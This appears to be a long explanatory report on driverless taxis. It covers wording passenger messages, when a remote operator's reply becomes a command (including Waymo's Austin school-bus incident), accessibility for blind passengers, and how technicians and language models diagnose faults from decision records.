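The car's assistant could avoid commenting on specific manoeuvres, as the recovered prompt for Waymo's assistant required. This rules out false explanations, but it doesn't help a passenger in a long stop decide whether to wait or call for help. The results of *When2Talk* suggest that people who distrust the car would dislike this policy most, although the study's selective agent still spoke at half of the events.

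Fixed status messages, filled in from the planner's variables, can give the recorded reason, and engineers can translate every sentence in advance. Their weakness is that a message like "there is a car ahead" can stay on the screen after it stops being useful. A timer can fix much of this by replacing the message after a minute or two with one that gives the waiting time and a way to reach a person.

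Answering open questions is the only policy that lets passengers ask what they want to know, such as why the taxi doesn't take another street, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. In *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked an image-and-text model about four driving scenes, with follow-up questions about causes and alternatives. It answered correctly on three. On the fourth, it gave a wrong explanation and could not justify it when asked a contrastive question. Four scenes are too few to estimate an error rate, and no passengers took part, but a passenger who couldn't see the planner's record would have had trouble telling which answer was wrong.

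Open-ended answers can also arrive late. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) tested a conversational agent in a prototype automated car on the road, and network problems sometimes delayed its replies. Most participants still found the agent natural and responsive. But it was designed to reduce fatigue, and a slow reply does more harm when a passenger asks about a manoeuvre already under way.

None of these studies compared the three policies, but on this evidence fixed messages are the best default, because they give a reason and limit the ways it can be wrong. An assistant could also answer passengers' questions if it reads the same decision record and says so when the record doesn't contain the reason. It would still need testing with real passengers, because generated text often doesn't match what the car does.

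### Wording for the van

The message should state the cause that the planner recorded, even when something else, such as the van, is easier to see.

Explanations can express uncertainty in plain words such as "may be", since a figure such as "confidence 0.31" would mean little to most passengers. Admitting doubt doesn't necessarily reduce trust. Du and colleagues cite two studies in which showing drivers the system's uncertainty increased their trust and helped them better understand its limits.

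The message should not include promises about the taxi's next move. "The taxi will pass the van in 20 seconds" presents an estimate as a commitment, and the passenger will notice if the taxi doesn't pass in time. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, adding a wrong action to a wrong reason lowered confidence by another 0.8 points.

Finally, the message should name controls that exist in that car and work at that moment. During one of Deng and He's rides, the car drove abnormally slowly, and the researcher panicked and wanted to get out but could not find a clearly visible emergency button. A "Pull over" button may not help while the taxi is boxed in behind the van, so a message about a long stop should direct passengers to support first. It should say that support already knows about the stop only if that is true.

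| Situation | Wording to avoid | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Van blocks the lane | "Don't worry, I've got this." | "The taxi has stopped because a delivery van is blocking the lane." |
| Possible person behind the van | "Waiting for the van to move." | "The taxi has stopped because someone may be behind the van." |
| Stop has lasted two minutes | "We'll be moving again shortly." | "The taxi has waited two minutes behind a van. To talk to a person, press Support." |
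| No reason in the record | "Stopping for your safety." | "The taxi has stopped. The reason is not available. To talk to a person, press Support." |
| Passenger asks whether to get out here | "Yes, the road looks clear." | "This assistant can't check whether it is safe to get out. To talk to a person, press Support." |

The better versions say "the taxi" instead of "I" so that the assistant doesn't pose as the driver. They also leave out comforting phrases that would be the same whatever had happened. The experiments only partly support these rules, and none of them tested these sentences.

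### Passengers who cannot see the screen

A blind passenger can't check a message about a van by looking through the windscreen. When the car stops suddenly for a pedestrian in plain view, a sighted passenger might welcome silence, but the same silence could leave a blind passenger with no explanation. An agent that decides when to speak therefore needs to account for whether the passenger can see the road, and the passenger should be able to set this before the ride.

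*Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) studied what blind and low-vision people would need from fully automated vehicles. They wanted safety, social connection and control, with information on demand so that it would not overwhelm them. Smooth, predictable driving and clear cues such as the click of an indicator reassured them, and they used the vehicle's movements and sounds to orient themselves. Spoken messages should therefore be short and not drown out the indicator. The car could automatically say, "Stopped. A delivery van is blocking the lane," and give the waiting time or the other options if the passenger asked.

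Passengers need more detail about getting in and out than about the ride itself. Participants said safety mattered most when finding, boarding and leaving the vehicle, and they explored the doors by touch. A sighted interviewee in Deng and He's study had to walk along the road beside moving traffic because his robotaxi had dropped him next to 200 metres of guardrail. Before opening the door, a blind passenger would need to be told about the guardrail, which side the kerb is on, and whether the car has stopped short of the chosen point.

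The controls have to be accessible too. An instruction to press "Support" doesn't help someone who can't find a flat button on a touchscreen, so the car needs a raised button in a fixed place or a way to reach a person by voice. Deaf passengers need the same message as text and a way to contact support in writing. Kaufman and colleagues presented every explanation as both speech and text, partly for accessibility, and a robotaxi could do the same at little cost.

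## When does a remote operator's reply become a command?

A remote operator's reply is a command when the ADS acts on it and would have acted the same way on a wrong reply. This depends on whether the ADS can check the reply against its own evidence and overrule the operator based on that evidence.

### How Waymo's cars get help

In the procedure that Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes, the car starts the exchange. Waymo added details in a February 2026 letter to the US senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies about their remote staff. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, the answer from a developer of driverless trucks. The two Waymo documents give this sequence:

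1. The ADS meets something ambiguous, such as cones that could close either of two lanes, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification for it.
3. The agent looks at live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D graphic of what the car has detected, and can rewind the pictures.
4. The agent answers a question, asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposes a path.
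5. The ADS checks the reply against its surroundings and uses or rejects it.
6. The agent goes back into the pool and waits for a request from another car.

Most of these exchanges are questions and answers. The ADS keeps making its own decisions while it waits for a reply, and Waymo states in its letter that the system resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Waymo also cites a video of a car delaying a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route.

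According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. A senior team based only in the United States handled collisions and other complex events.

The median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds to the American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. An answer took "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent needed to look and respond. The agent's response time matters far more than the network delay, because a car approaching at 12 metres per second covers three metres in 250 milliseconds but 60 metres in five seconds.

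### Tesla's operators can drive the car

The other companies give their remote staff different powers. The table combines information from their letters with the delays reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice to a truck | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those the vehicle proposes | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
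| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, send commands and, as a last resort, drive | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions and propose paths | Median 150 or 250 ms |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla's letter lists commands that its operators can send, including a short nudge forwards or backwards and a change of destination. If nothing else works, an operator can take direct control of a car moving at no more than 2 miles per hour and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Such direct control meets SAE International's definition of remote driving. Tesla says it lets the operator move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

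Delay is a more direct danger here. If the picture and the operator's braking command each took 150 milliseconds to arrive, a car at 10 miles per hour would travel 1.3 metres before it began to brake, plus the distance it covered while the operator reacted. A low speed limit keeps that distance short. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no comparable limit for remote assistance.

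Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, with fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus heading west had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and remain stopped.

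According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same, but nobody crashed.

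This March 2026 account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. When the investigation opened in January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gave its expected length as 12 to 14 months. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman allowed 12 to 24 months for the final report and warned against trying to anticipate the NTSB's analysis.

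A software fault had already caused similar incidents in 2025. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo explained that some cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too soon because the ADS had wrongly concluded that it was in the bus's way. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 vehicles on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street. The January incident may have a different cause, because it included a human reply that the recall report does not mention, but the NTSB is still investigating all of the Austin incidents.

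The regulator is also examining whether the update worked. On 9 November 2026 it opened a review of 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations had occurred after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the reply. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds doesn't explain it well either, because the car had already stopped and other vehicles had gone by before the agent answered, though this connection may have been slower than usual.

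### How one word released the car

The question asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "no" is the right answer if either is false. An agent who mistook the bus for a lorry and an agent who thought the lights were off would both have answered "no". If the ADS was confident that the vehicle was a school bus but unsure about the lights, it could not tell which part the agent was denying.

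The question also didn't mention what would follow from the answer. "No" removed the car's reason for staying stopped, even though it sounds like a label for a picture. Four human drivers had just passed the bus, which could make an observer think the signals were off, but nobody has established that this influenced the agent.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much one answer can change the car's estimate. Suppose the camera data give a 90 percent probability that the signals are active, or odds of 9:1, and agents answer correctly 98 percent of the time. A "No" is then 49 times as likely when the signals are off as when they are on (0.98 ÷ 0.02), so it cuts the odds to 9:49, or a 16 percent chance that the signals are active.

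Whether the car should go depends on the cost of each error. Let *W* be the cost of waiting for no reason, *H* the average cost of passing a bus with active signals, and *p* the probability that they are active. Passing is the better choice only if

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* < *W* / (*W* + *H*)

If *H* is 1,000 times *W*, the limit is about 0.1 percent, far below 16 percent. To get the probability that low, agents would have to send a false "No" for only about one in 9,000 active buses. A second "No" from another agent would reduce the probability to 0.4 percent at best, and two people looking at the same unclear picture are likely to make the same mistake.

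If the cameras had put the probability at only 1 percent, the same "No" would have reduced it to 0.02 percent, and the car could reasonably have gone. A one-word answer can settle a small doubt, but it shouldn't overrule strong evidence for stopping. The NTSB has not published how the ADS classified the bus or its lights, so nobody outside the investigation can tell which case the Austin incident resembles.

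### A better question

A better message would ask about the bus and its signals separately, show the evidence, and make staying put the default. It would carry the identifier and expiry time that any option message needs. With invented sensor readings, it might look like this:

> The car has stopped for what is probably a school bus, stopped on the other side of the road. The car will stay stopped unless you release it. It detected a red light in some images, but the stop arms are unclear. An enlarged video is available. The pavement behind the bus is hidden from the cameras. Other cars have passed, but this does not show that the signals are off.

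The agent would then choose from four replies:

| Reply | What the car does | Cost if the reply is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School bus, signals active | Stays until the signals stop | Perhaps a minute's delay |
| Can't tell | Stays and sends new pictures to a second agent | Perhaps a minute's delay |
| School bus, signals off | Checks again for red lights and stop arms, and goes only if it finds neither | The car passes while children may be crossing |
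| Not a school bus | Checks the vehicle type and signals again before going | The car passes while children may be crossing |

The last column shows that the two kinds of error are not equally serious. A trainer can also use it to explain why "can't tell" is a good answer. Separate replies let the ADS detect a conflict. If it assigns a 99 percent probability to the vehicle being a school bus and the agent selects "Not a school bus", it can keep the car where it is and repeat the question.

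The message takes longer to read than a single question, although a minute's wait does little harm here. Showing the car's own readings could also lead an agent to repeat the car's mistake. One remedy is to show the video first and reveal the readings only after the agent has answered. The message is an untested draft, so operators would need to try both versions.

### Does one decisive input make someone a driver?

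Waymo says its agents advise the automated driving system (ADS), which does the driving. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, the company described an agent's information as "just one additional input". Phil Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years' experience in self-driving car safety, objects in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal is also just one of many inputs to the computer that sets a modern car's power, yet the person pressing it is driving.

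He accepts that Waymo's agents don't steer or brake, but he argues that recognising the colour of a traffic light is part of driving, so a person who supplies the colour has done part of the driving. He adds that being "in charge" of a task is different from performing all of it. In his view, a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for some tens of seconds while it requests help, then returns to Level 4.

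SAE International's wording supports Waymo on the narrow question of what to call the work, because it classes even an instruction to drive past an empty bag as remote assistance. The comparison with Level 2 is also weak. A Level 2 driver must supervise constantly and be able to brake at once, but Waymo's agent can do neither, and the ADS keeps avoiding collisions throughout.

Koopman's main argument still holds despite this. Under J3016, watching the road and recognising what is on it are part of the driving task, and on East Oltorf Street the car's next move depended on what a person recognised. An engineering standard can't determine whether that made the agent a driver in law. Koopman thinks it matters more whether the car and the agent together are safe enough.

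### Can the ADS detect and refuse bad advice?

The disagreement would matter much less if cars reliably refused wrong replies. All seven companies gave assurances that their cars would do so, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the Austin case casts doubt on those assurances. They are probably more reliable for some replies than for others.

An ADS can check a proposed path fairly well. If an agent draws a path around the delivery van and a cyclist is about to enter that path, the ADS can detect the cyclist without the agent's help and wait. Motional's letter describes the same check for an object in the planned path.

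Factual answers are harder for the ADS to check, because it often requests them when its own sensor data is inconclusive. If the cameras can't show whether the bus's lights are flashing, the ADS has little evidence to check a "No" against. Checking is easier when the ADS requests only confirmation, as Waymo's cars sometimes do, because it can compare the reply with its own assessment.

"Unsafe" can also mean two things. A collision check tests whether the car is about to hit something it has detected. The school bus rule protects children nobody has detected yet, such as one about to run out from in front of the bus. An ADS could therefore refuse every path that leads to a collision with something it has detected and still accept a reply that makes it break this rule. The lack of a crash in Austin doesn't show that the ADS had checked the advice properly.

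Engineers could measure this by replaying recorded scenes with deliberately wrong replies and counting the refusals for each type of question. If a car refused 95 of 100 dangerous paths but only 20 of 100 false answers about buses, the overall rate of 58 percent would hide the problem with buses. Waymo wrote to Markey that it tests the refusal of unsafe paths in every software release, but gave no rates. An outside audit by TÜV SÜD in 2025 found that Waymo's practices followed industry guidance on remote assistance, but this does not show how often a car catches a wrong answer.

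The companies also declined to disclose how often their cars get human help. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks the figures would show how limited the systems are, according to Futurism. Waymo has a reasonable objection to publishing a bare count of requests, since its cars resolve most of them without an answer. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the car's driving plan. That figure avoids the problem, and Waymo treated it as confidential too.

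A car that refused human input too readily would also cause problems. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). If the car had refused that request without good reason, it would have kept blocking the lane.

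### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission what happened next.

For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for replies, which added to the congestion. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that these cars blocked others. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

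Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. That total includes stops for ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the remaining stops, at most 63, people had to retrieve the car. Emergency workers moved two cars by hand.

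A queue like this can form quickly once requests exceed what the staff can handle. Suppose 70 agents each need 20 seconds per request, so together they answer 210 a minute. If 600 cars each send a request every three minutes, 200 arrive each minute and the staff can just keep up. With 800 cars, 267 arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 57 a minute. After ten minutes, about 570 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait almost three minutes more. These numbers are invented, but they show why a system that runs well for hours can then fail within an hour.

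Staffing for an average day is inadequate because one event can make hundreds of cars send the same request at once. Hiring more agents would help less than removing the need for those requests. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer.

A blackout can create other kinds of doubt. Police officers may direct traffic by hand, for example, and information that the power is out isn't enough for a car to interpret their gestures. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 because the cars had trouble at manually controlled junctions and in closed freeway lanes.

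The power cut also supports part of Koopman's argument. Waymo wrote in its filing that cars which ask for confirmation at a dark traffic light wait until an agent has dealt with the request, so for those cars the reply was permission to move.

### Germany: the vehicle proposes, a person approves

German law makes the approval of manoeuvres part of the vehicle's design. Sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG) govern driverless vehicles in approved areas. Section 1d requires the technical supervisor to be a natural person who can deactivate the driving function and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly.

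If the taxi behind the van could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line, sections 1e and 1f would require the following:

1. The vehicle puts itself into a minimal-risk condition, for example by stopping in a safe place.
2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor assesses a proposal and releases it only if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety.
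4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

For other difficulties, the law also lets the supervisor specify a manoeuvre. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre, and if it would endanger people, reject it and enter a minimal-risk condition. The vehicle must also enter this condition if the radio link fails. German law therefore requires what the companies in Markey's inquiry present as a feature of their systems.

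A separate ordinance, the AFGBV, sets out the technical and operating requirements. When it took effect in 2022, it required supervisors to have a driving licence and either an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification. This is much stricter than the driving licence and company training that most American operators describe.

The German procedure would have improved the exchange in Austin, because a proposal such as "Pass the stopped school bus" names the manoeuvre that the person is approving. May Mobility and Motional already let the vehicle propose and the agent approve. But a supervisor who misreads the picture can still approve a bad proposal, and the vehicle can fulfil its duty to refuse only if it recognises the danger.

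### Rules in the United States, the UK and the UN

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The road safety regulator can investigate defects and oversee recalls. According to Zoox's letter, the regulator has also given Zoox an exemption for its purpose-built vehicle that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. The NTSB can only make recommendations. California requires training for remote staff and requires companies to report stoppages, but a stoppage report would not have captured the Austin error, in which the car moved when it should have stayed stopped.

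Under section 1 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. An agent who answers one question and then leaves would probably not be monitoring in this sense, whereas a remote driver would be controlling the vehicle. For journeys with no responsible person aboard, the Act provides for licensed operators who detect and respond to problems. It leaves the detailed duties to further regulations, so it does not specify how a car must check a reply.

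Since 2022, Article 34 *bis* of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has treated the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle uses an ADS that complies with the relevant technical rules and with national law on its operation. The article applies only in countries that have such laws, and those countries decide what effect a remote operator's reply may have.

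## How do explanations help maintenance staff review a vehicle?

A technician reviews a driverless taxi after the trip, often with little more than a complaint to go on. Suppose a passenger reports that the taxi stopped behind a delivery van for two minutes while the screen showed "Yielding to pedestrian", although nobody was in sight. The message can help the technician find the right moment in the log, but the technician can't tell from it whether anything needs repair.

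### Six possible findings

The same stop could have any of six causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Finding | Evidence that would support it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | One sensor reports an object that the others should also detect but don't | Workshop cleans, repairs or replaces the sensor |
| Calibration error | Two sensors place the same object in different positions, always with the same offset | Workshop recalibrates |
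| Wrong map data | The sensors agree with one another but not with the map | Map team |
| Software error | Good sensor data lead to the same mistake in every replay | Developers |
| Correct behaviour in a hard scene | Somebody was there, or the sensors could not rule it out | Nobody |
| Wrong explanation of correct behaviour | The planner had a valid reason that the message does not name | Team that maintains the messages |

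*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, makes a similar distinction. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure. It puts false and missed detections in a separate category of hazards that arise without a system fault. The difference matters in a workshop because a new camera won't help if the software sometimes mistakes a post for a person. Dirt on a lens could belong in either category, and the regulation doesn't include it among its examples of outside disturbances, which include fog, rain, shadows and sunlight.

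### A decision record for the van stop

To tell these causes apart, the technician needs a fuller decision record than the short one for the first van stop. The values below are invented. In this version the taxi has a clear view of the oncoming lane and a large enough gap, so only the reported pedestrian keeps it from passing.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:07.4 |
| Software | Planner 8.3; perception 5.1; map of 20 November |
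| Sensor health | Front camera working, image clarity 0.68 (warning below 0.60); lidar and radar working; last calibration 12 days ago |
| Detected objects | Van, stationary, 8.2 m ahead, confidence 0.97 (camera, lidar, radar) |
| | Pedestrian beside the van, 9 m ahead, confidence 0.58 (camera only) |
| | Oncoming car, 140 m from the end of the manoeuvre, confidence 0.93 (lidar, radar) |
| Options | Wait: allowed |
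| | Pass on the left: gap 140 m, 84 m needed, met; distance to pedestrian 0.4 m, 1.5 m needed, refused |
| | Take another street: allowed, about 240 s longer |
| Chosen trajectory | Standstill for the next 5 s |
| Controller | Brake hold requested; brake hold measured |
| Message shown | "Yielding to pedestrian", on the passenger's and operator's screens |
| Human reply | 14:32:49: operator chose "Keep waiting"; ADS accepted |

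The most useful detail here is the list of sensors that reported each detection. Staff could not tell from a confidence of 0.58 alone that only the camera had reported a pedestrian. A camera with a dirty lens may still be described as "working" because it still delivers images.

The operator had already seen the message, so their reply doesn't confirm that somebody was there. The record therefore has to include what the operator could see before replying.

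### From the complaint to the work order

At ten plans a second, a two-minute stop produces 1,200 records and an eight-hour shift produces 288,000. The time in the complaint is only a rough guide. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which operates driverless mining trucks, has the same problem with its fault tickets. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) report that the time on a ticket can be several minutes after the fault began, because people often write tickets after the truck has stopped.

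For the taxi, the review could go as follows:

1. The technician searches the log around the reported time for "Yielding to pedestrian" and opens the first record with that message.
2. The technician compares the text with the signals. The camera reported a pedestrian, but the lidar, which had a clear line of sight to the same spot, detected nothing there.
3. The technician replays the scene with the recorded software versions and checks that the taxi stops again. If it doesn't, the replay lacks something that mattered and can't support a diagnosis.
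4. The technician changes one suspected cause at a time. With the pedestrian deleted from the object list, the planner passes the van, so the detection caused the stop. With a dark patch in the camera image filled in, the detection disappears. Filling in a patch of the same size elsewhere changes nothing.
5. The technician classifies the case as a sensor fault, probably dirt on the lens.
6. A person with authority over repairs checks the evidence and opens a work order to photograph, clean and test the camera.

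The fourth step needs both edits because deleting the detected pedestrian tests only the planner, and would give the same result whether or not the pedestrian was real. Editing the image is needed to test what produced the detection.

ROCAS, a tool that Seegers and colleagues describe, can automate part of this step by rerunning an accident many times while changing software and physical settings. It needs a scene that a simulator can replay, which a recording from the road doesn't always provide.

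### How dirt becomes a pedestrian

Suppose a splash of mud has dried on the camera's lens. On most streets the background behind it keeps changing, and the perception software's confidence that it is a pedestrian stays too low to affect the driving. When the car is behind a white van, the mud looks like a dark upright figure, and the confidence rises to 0.58. The planner keeps the car 1.5 metres away from any possible pedestrian, so the car doesn't pass the van. The template then turns the failed check into "Yielding to pedestrian".

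The message is wrong about the street, although everything after the detection works as designed. It is still faithful, because the planner did stop for what it had recorded as a pedestrian, so intervention tests and run-time monitors would reveal no fault.

The health check may also miss the dirt if it averages clarity over the whole image, because one small mark hardly changes the average. Earlier images give a better clue, since a real person's position in the picture changes as the taxi approaches, while a mark on the lens stays at the same pixels on every street.

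A technician who trusted the message would conclude that the taxi had behaved correctly and close the complaint. The taxi would then return to the road with a dirty camera, and the same mark could hide a real pedestrian.

### The message as an index

The message is most useful for finding the relevant evidence. It gives the technician a time, an object and a failed check. The technician then has to use the signals from that time to determine whether the object existed, because the message is derived from the camera's detection and can't confirm that detection.

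The same applies to text from a VLA model. In an example from NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 generates text about nudging left to keep clear of construction cones. An auditor could search for every message that mentions cones, but would need the images to check whether the cones were really there.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a debate among the drafters of a standard on transparency in autonomous systems. An explanation can make some information easier to use, but it is the system's own interpretation and could add errors or bias to the report.

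An explanation should not by itself trigger a repair, recalibration or software change. Recalibrating a camera that was correctly aligned may introduce an error. Cleaning a lens before photographing it destroys the best evidence of what happened. A software change is even riskier because it can alter every vehicle in the fleet.

The fault may also lie outside the individual vehicle. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an investigation the regulator opened into an estimated 2,000 vehicles after a media report about one car in Atlanta. The car had stopped for a school bus, then driven around the front of it while children were getting off. NHTSA wanted to know how the driving system was designed to comply with school bus laws, which a workshop might not have learned by inspecting that car's cameras.

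### Language models and fault diagnosis

*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models for log analysis, describes root-cause analysis as aiming to identify the most likely cause of an incident and give operators evidence they can act on. Seegers and colleagues tested how well language models do this with 12 past incidents from Volvo's driverless trucks, each with a short ticket and a recording of the drive.

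Conventional programs first picked out unusual signals and events, and a language model condensed them into a timeline. Four or five separate sessions of the same model then looked for causes by different methods. The software combined their answers and ranked a cause higher if several sessions found it. The researchers compared the three highest-ranked causes with the fix engineers eventually made. As a baseline, they ran a single session with the same model and tools.

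| Result | Several sessions | Single session |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faulty module | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Found the faulty file | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Found the faulty function | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

As Seegers and colleagues acknowledge, a difference of two cases in 12 may be chance.

The models were better at finding the code than at explaining the failure. Two engineers from the driving software team judged whether any of the three causes identified the defect. One accepted a cause in nine cases and the other in four. In three cases the models named a file or module that the fix had changed, but both engineers rejected all three causes. The timeline was more dependable, and both engineers found that it narrowed the search to the right area in eight cases, including two in which neither accepted any of the causes. However, they knew the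 fix when they gave these ratings, which may have made the timeline look more helpful than it would be in a live investigation.

A theory in the ticket could mislead the models. In one test, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp that represented a forbidden drop, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the ramp. The person who reported this blamed the speed control because the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit. In fact, the extra speed had switched off the search for ground that the truck must not drive on. The single session followed the reporter's theory in all three of its answers. In the larger system, only one session received the theory, and another found the real cause, though that answer ended up in third place. Discarding such theories altogether would still have been a mistake, because in another incident only the session that received the reporter's theory found the correct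 cause.

A message from the car can mislead a technician in the same way, because "Yielding to pedestrian" suggests an answer before anyone has looked at the signals. A workshop could borrow Volvo's arrangement. One person would use the message to find the record, then tell a second person only the time, not the message. The second person would examine the signals, and the first would then look for evidence against the message.

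Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026), in *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models*, tested four smaller language models on sensor data from a simulated petrol engine. They injected six kinds of fault and trained each model to name the fault from a short text summary of the signals. Two models classified 31 of 38 recordings correctly (81.6 percent), and a third classified 29 correctly. The fourth got only four right, fewer than expected from random guessing, because it gave nearly every recording the same label. With so few recordings, the best models' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 91 percent.

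Many of the errors involved two accelerator pedal faults, random noise and a constant offset, which looked much alike in the text summaries. Abboush and colleagues state that the explanations "stayed plausible even when a label was wrong". If so, a technician could not detect a wrong diagnosis by reading the reason for it. But the scored answers contained only a label, and the researchers report no figures for the quality of the explanations. Every recording also contained a fault, so the models never had to conclude that nothing was wrong, a decision technicians face constantly.

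None of these studies measured whether maintenance staff diagnose a driverless vehicle better with its explanations than without them. Volvo's raters were software engineers. *autowerkstatt4null* (Bökelmann, Glitza and Holmes, 2026) is more relevant to workshops. It describes a diagnostics platform for independent garages, developed with user feedback. The platform combines measuring equipment, remote analysis and training for technicians, but it does not explain driving decisions.

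Any trial with maintenance staff should also take their experience into account. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) cites research showing that repair technicians often rely on informal rules, repeated tests and knowledge they share locally. A technician may know that the depot's washing machine leaves streaks on the left camera. Decision records don't contain this kind of knowledge, so the review form needs a space where technicians can add it.

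### Ranking cases and altering vehicles

Fleet operators may not be able to have people review every stop by hand, and automatic triage would probably save them a great deal of time. The arguments against automatic repairs don't rule it out. A model could sort 500 stops by how likely they are to involve a sensor fault, group the ones that involve the same camera, and suggest which signals to check first. If it ranks a case wrongly, a technician loses a few minutes on it.

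If the same model could order recalibrations, its mistakes would change how vehicles are calibrated. At an accuracy of 81.6 percent, it would mislabel 92 of 500 cases. The number could be higher, because the accuracy was measured only on recordings that contained a fault, and most long stops probably don't involve one.

Requiring a high score before a repair starts would not necessarily help. Across all 36 causes that Volvo's system proposed, its scores had almost no correlation with the engineers' ratings (0.02). Seegers and colleagues designed the scores to rank causes within one incident, not to compare causes across incidents, so an operator could not use them to decide which diagnoses are safe to act on.

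Ranking the cases creates a risk that nobody will ever open those at the bottom of the list. Reviewing a small random sample of them would show whether the model is missing a type of fault.

Some automatic responses are still sensible, such as washing a lens when measured clarity falls below a limit or ending a trip safely when a sensor stops delivering data. These depend on a measurement and a tested threshold, so they would work just as well with the messages switched off.

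### What vehicles have to record

IEEE 7001, the standard whose draft Winfield and colleagues describe, comes closest to asking for a record like the taxi's. It sets levels of transparency for five groups of people. For accident investigators, the draft's levels build on one another:

| Level | What the system must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
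| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the outputs that move the machine |
| 3 | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Level 4 requires reasons but not full sentences, so an entry such as "distance 0.4 m, 1.5 m needed" would arguably be enough. For ordinary users, level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?" in text or speech.

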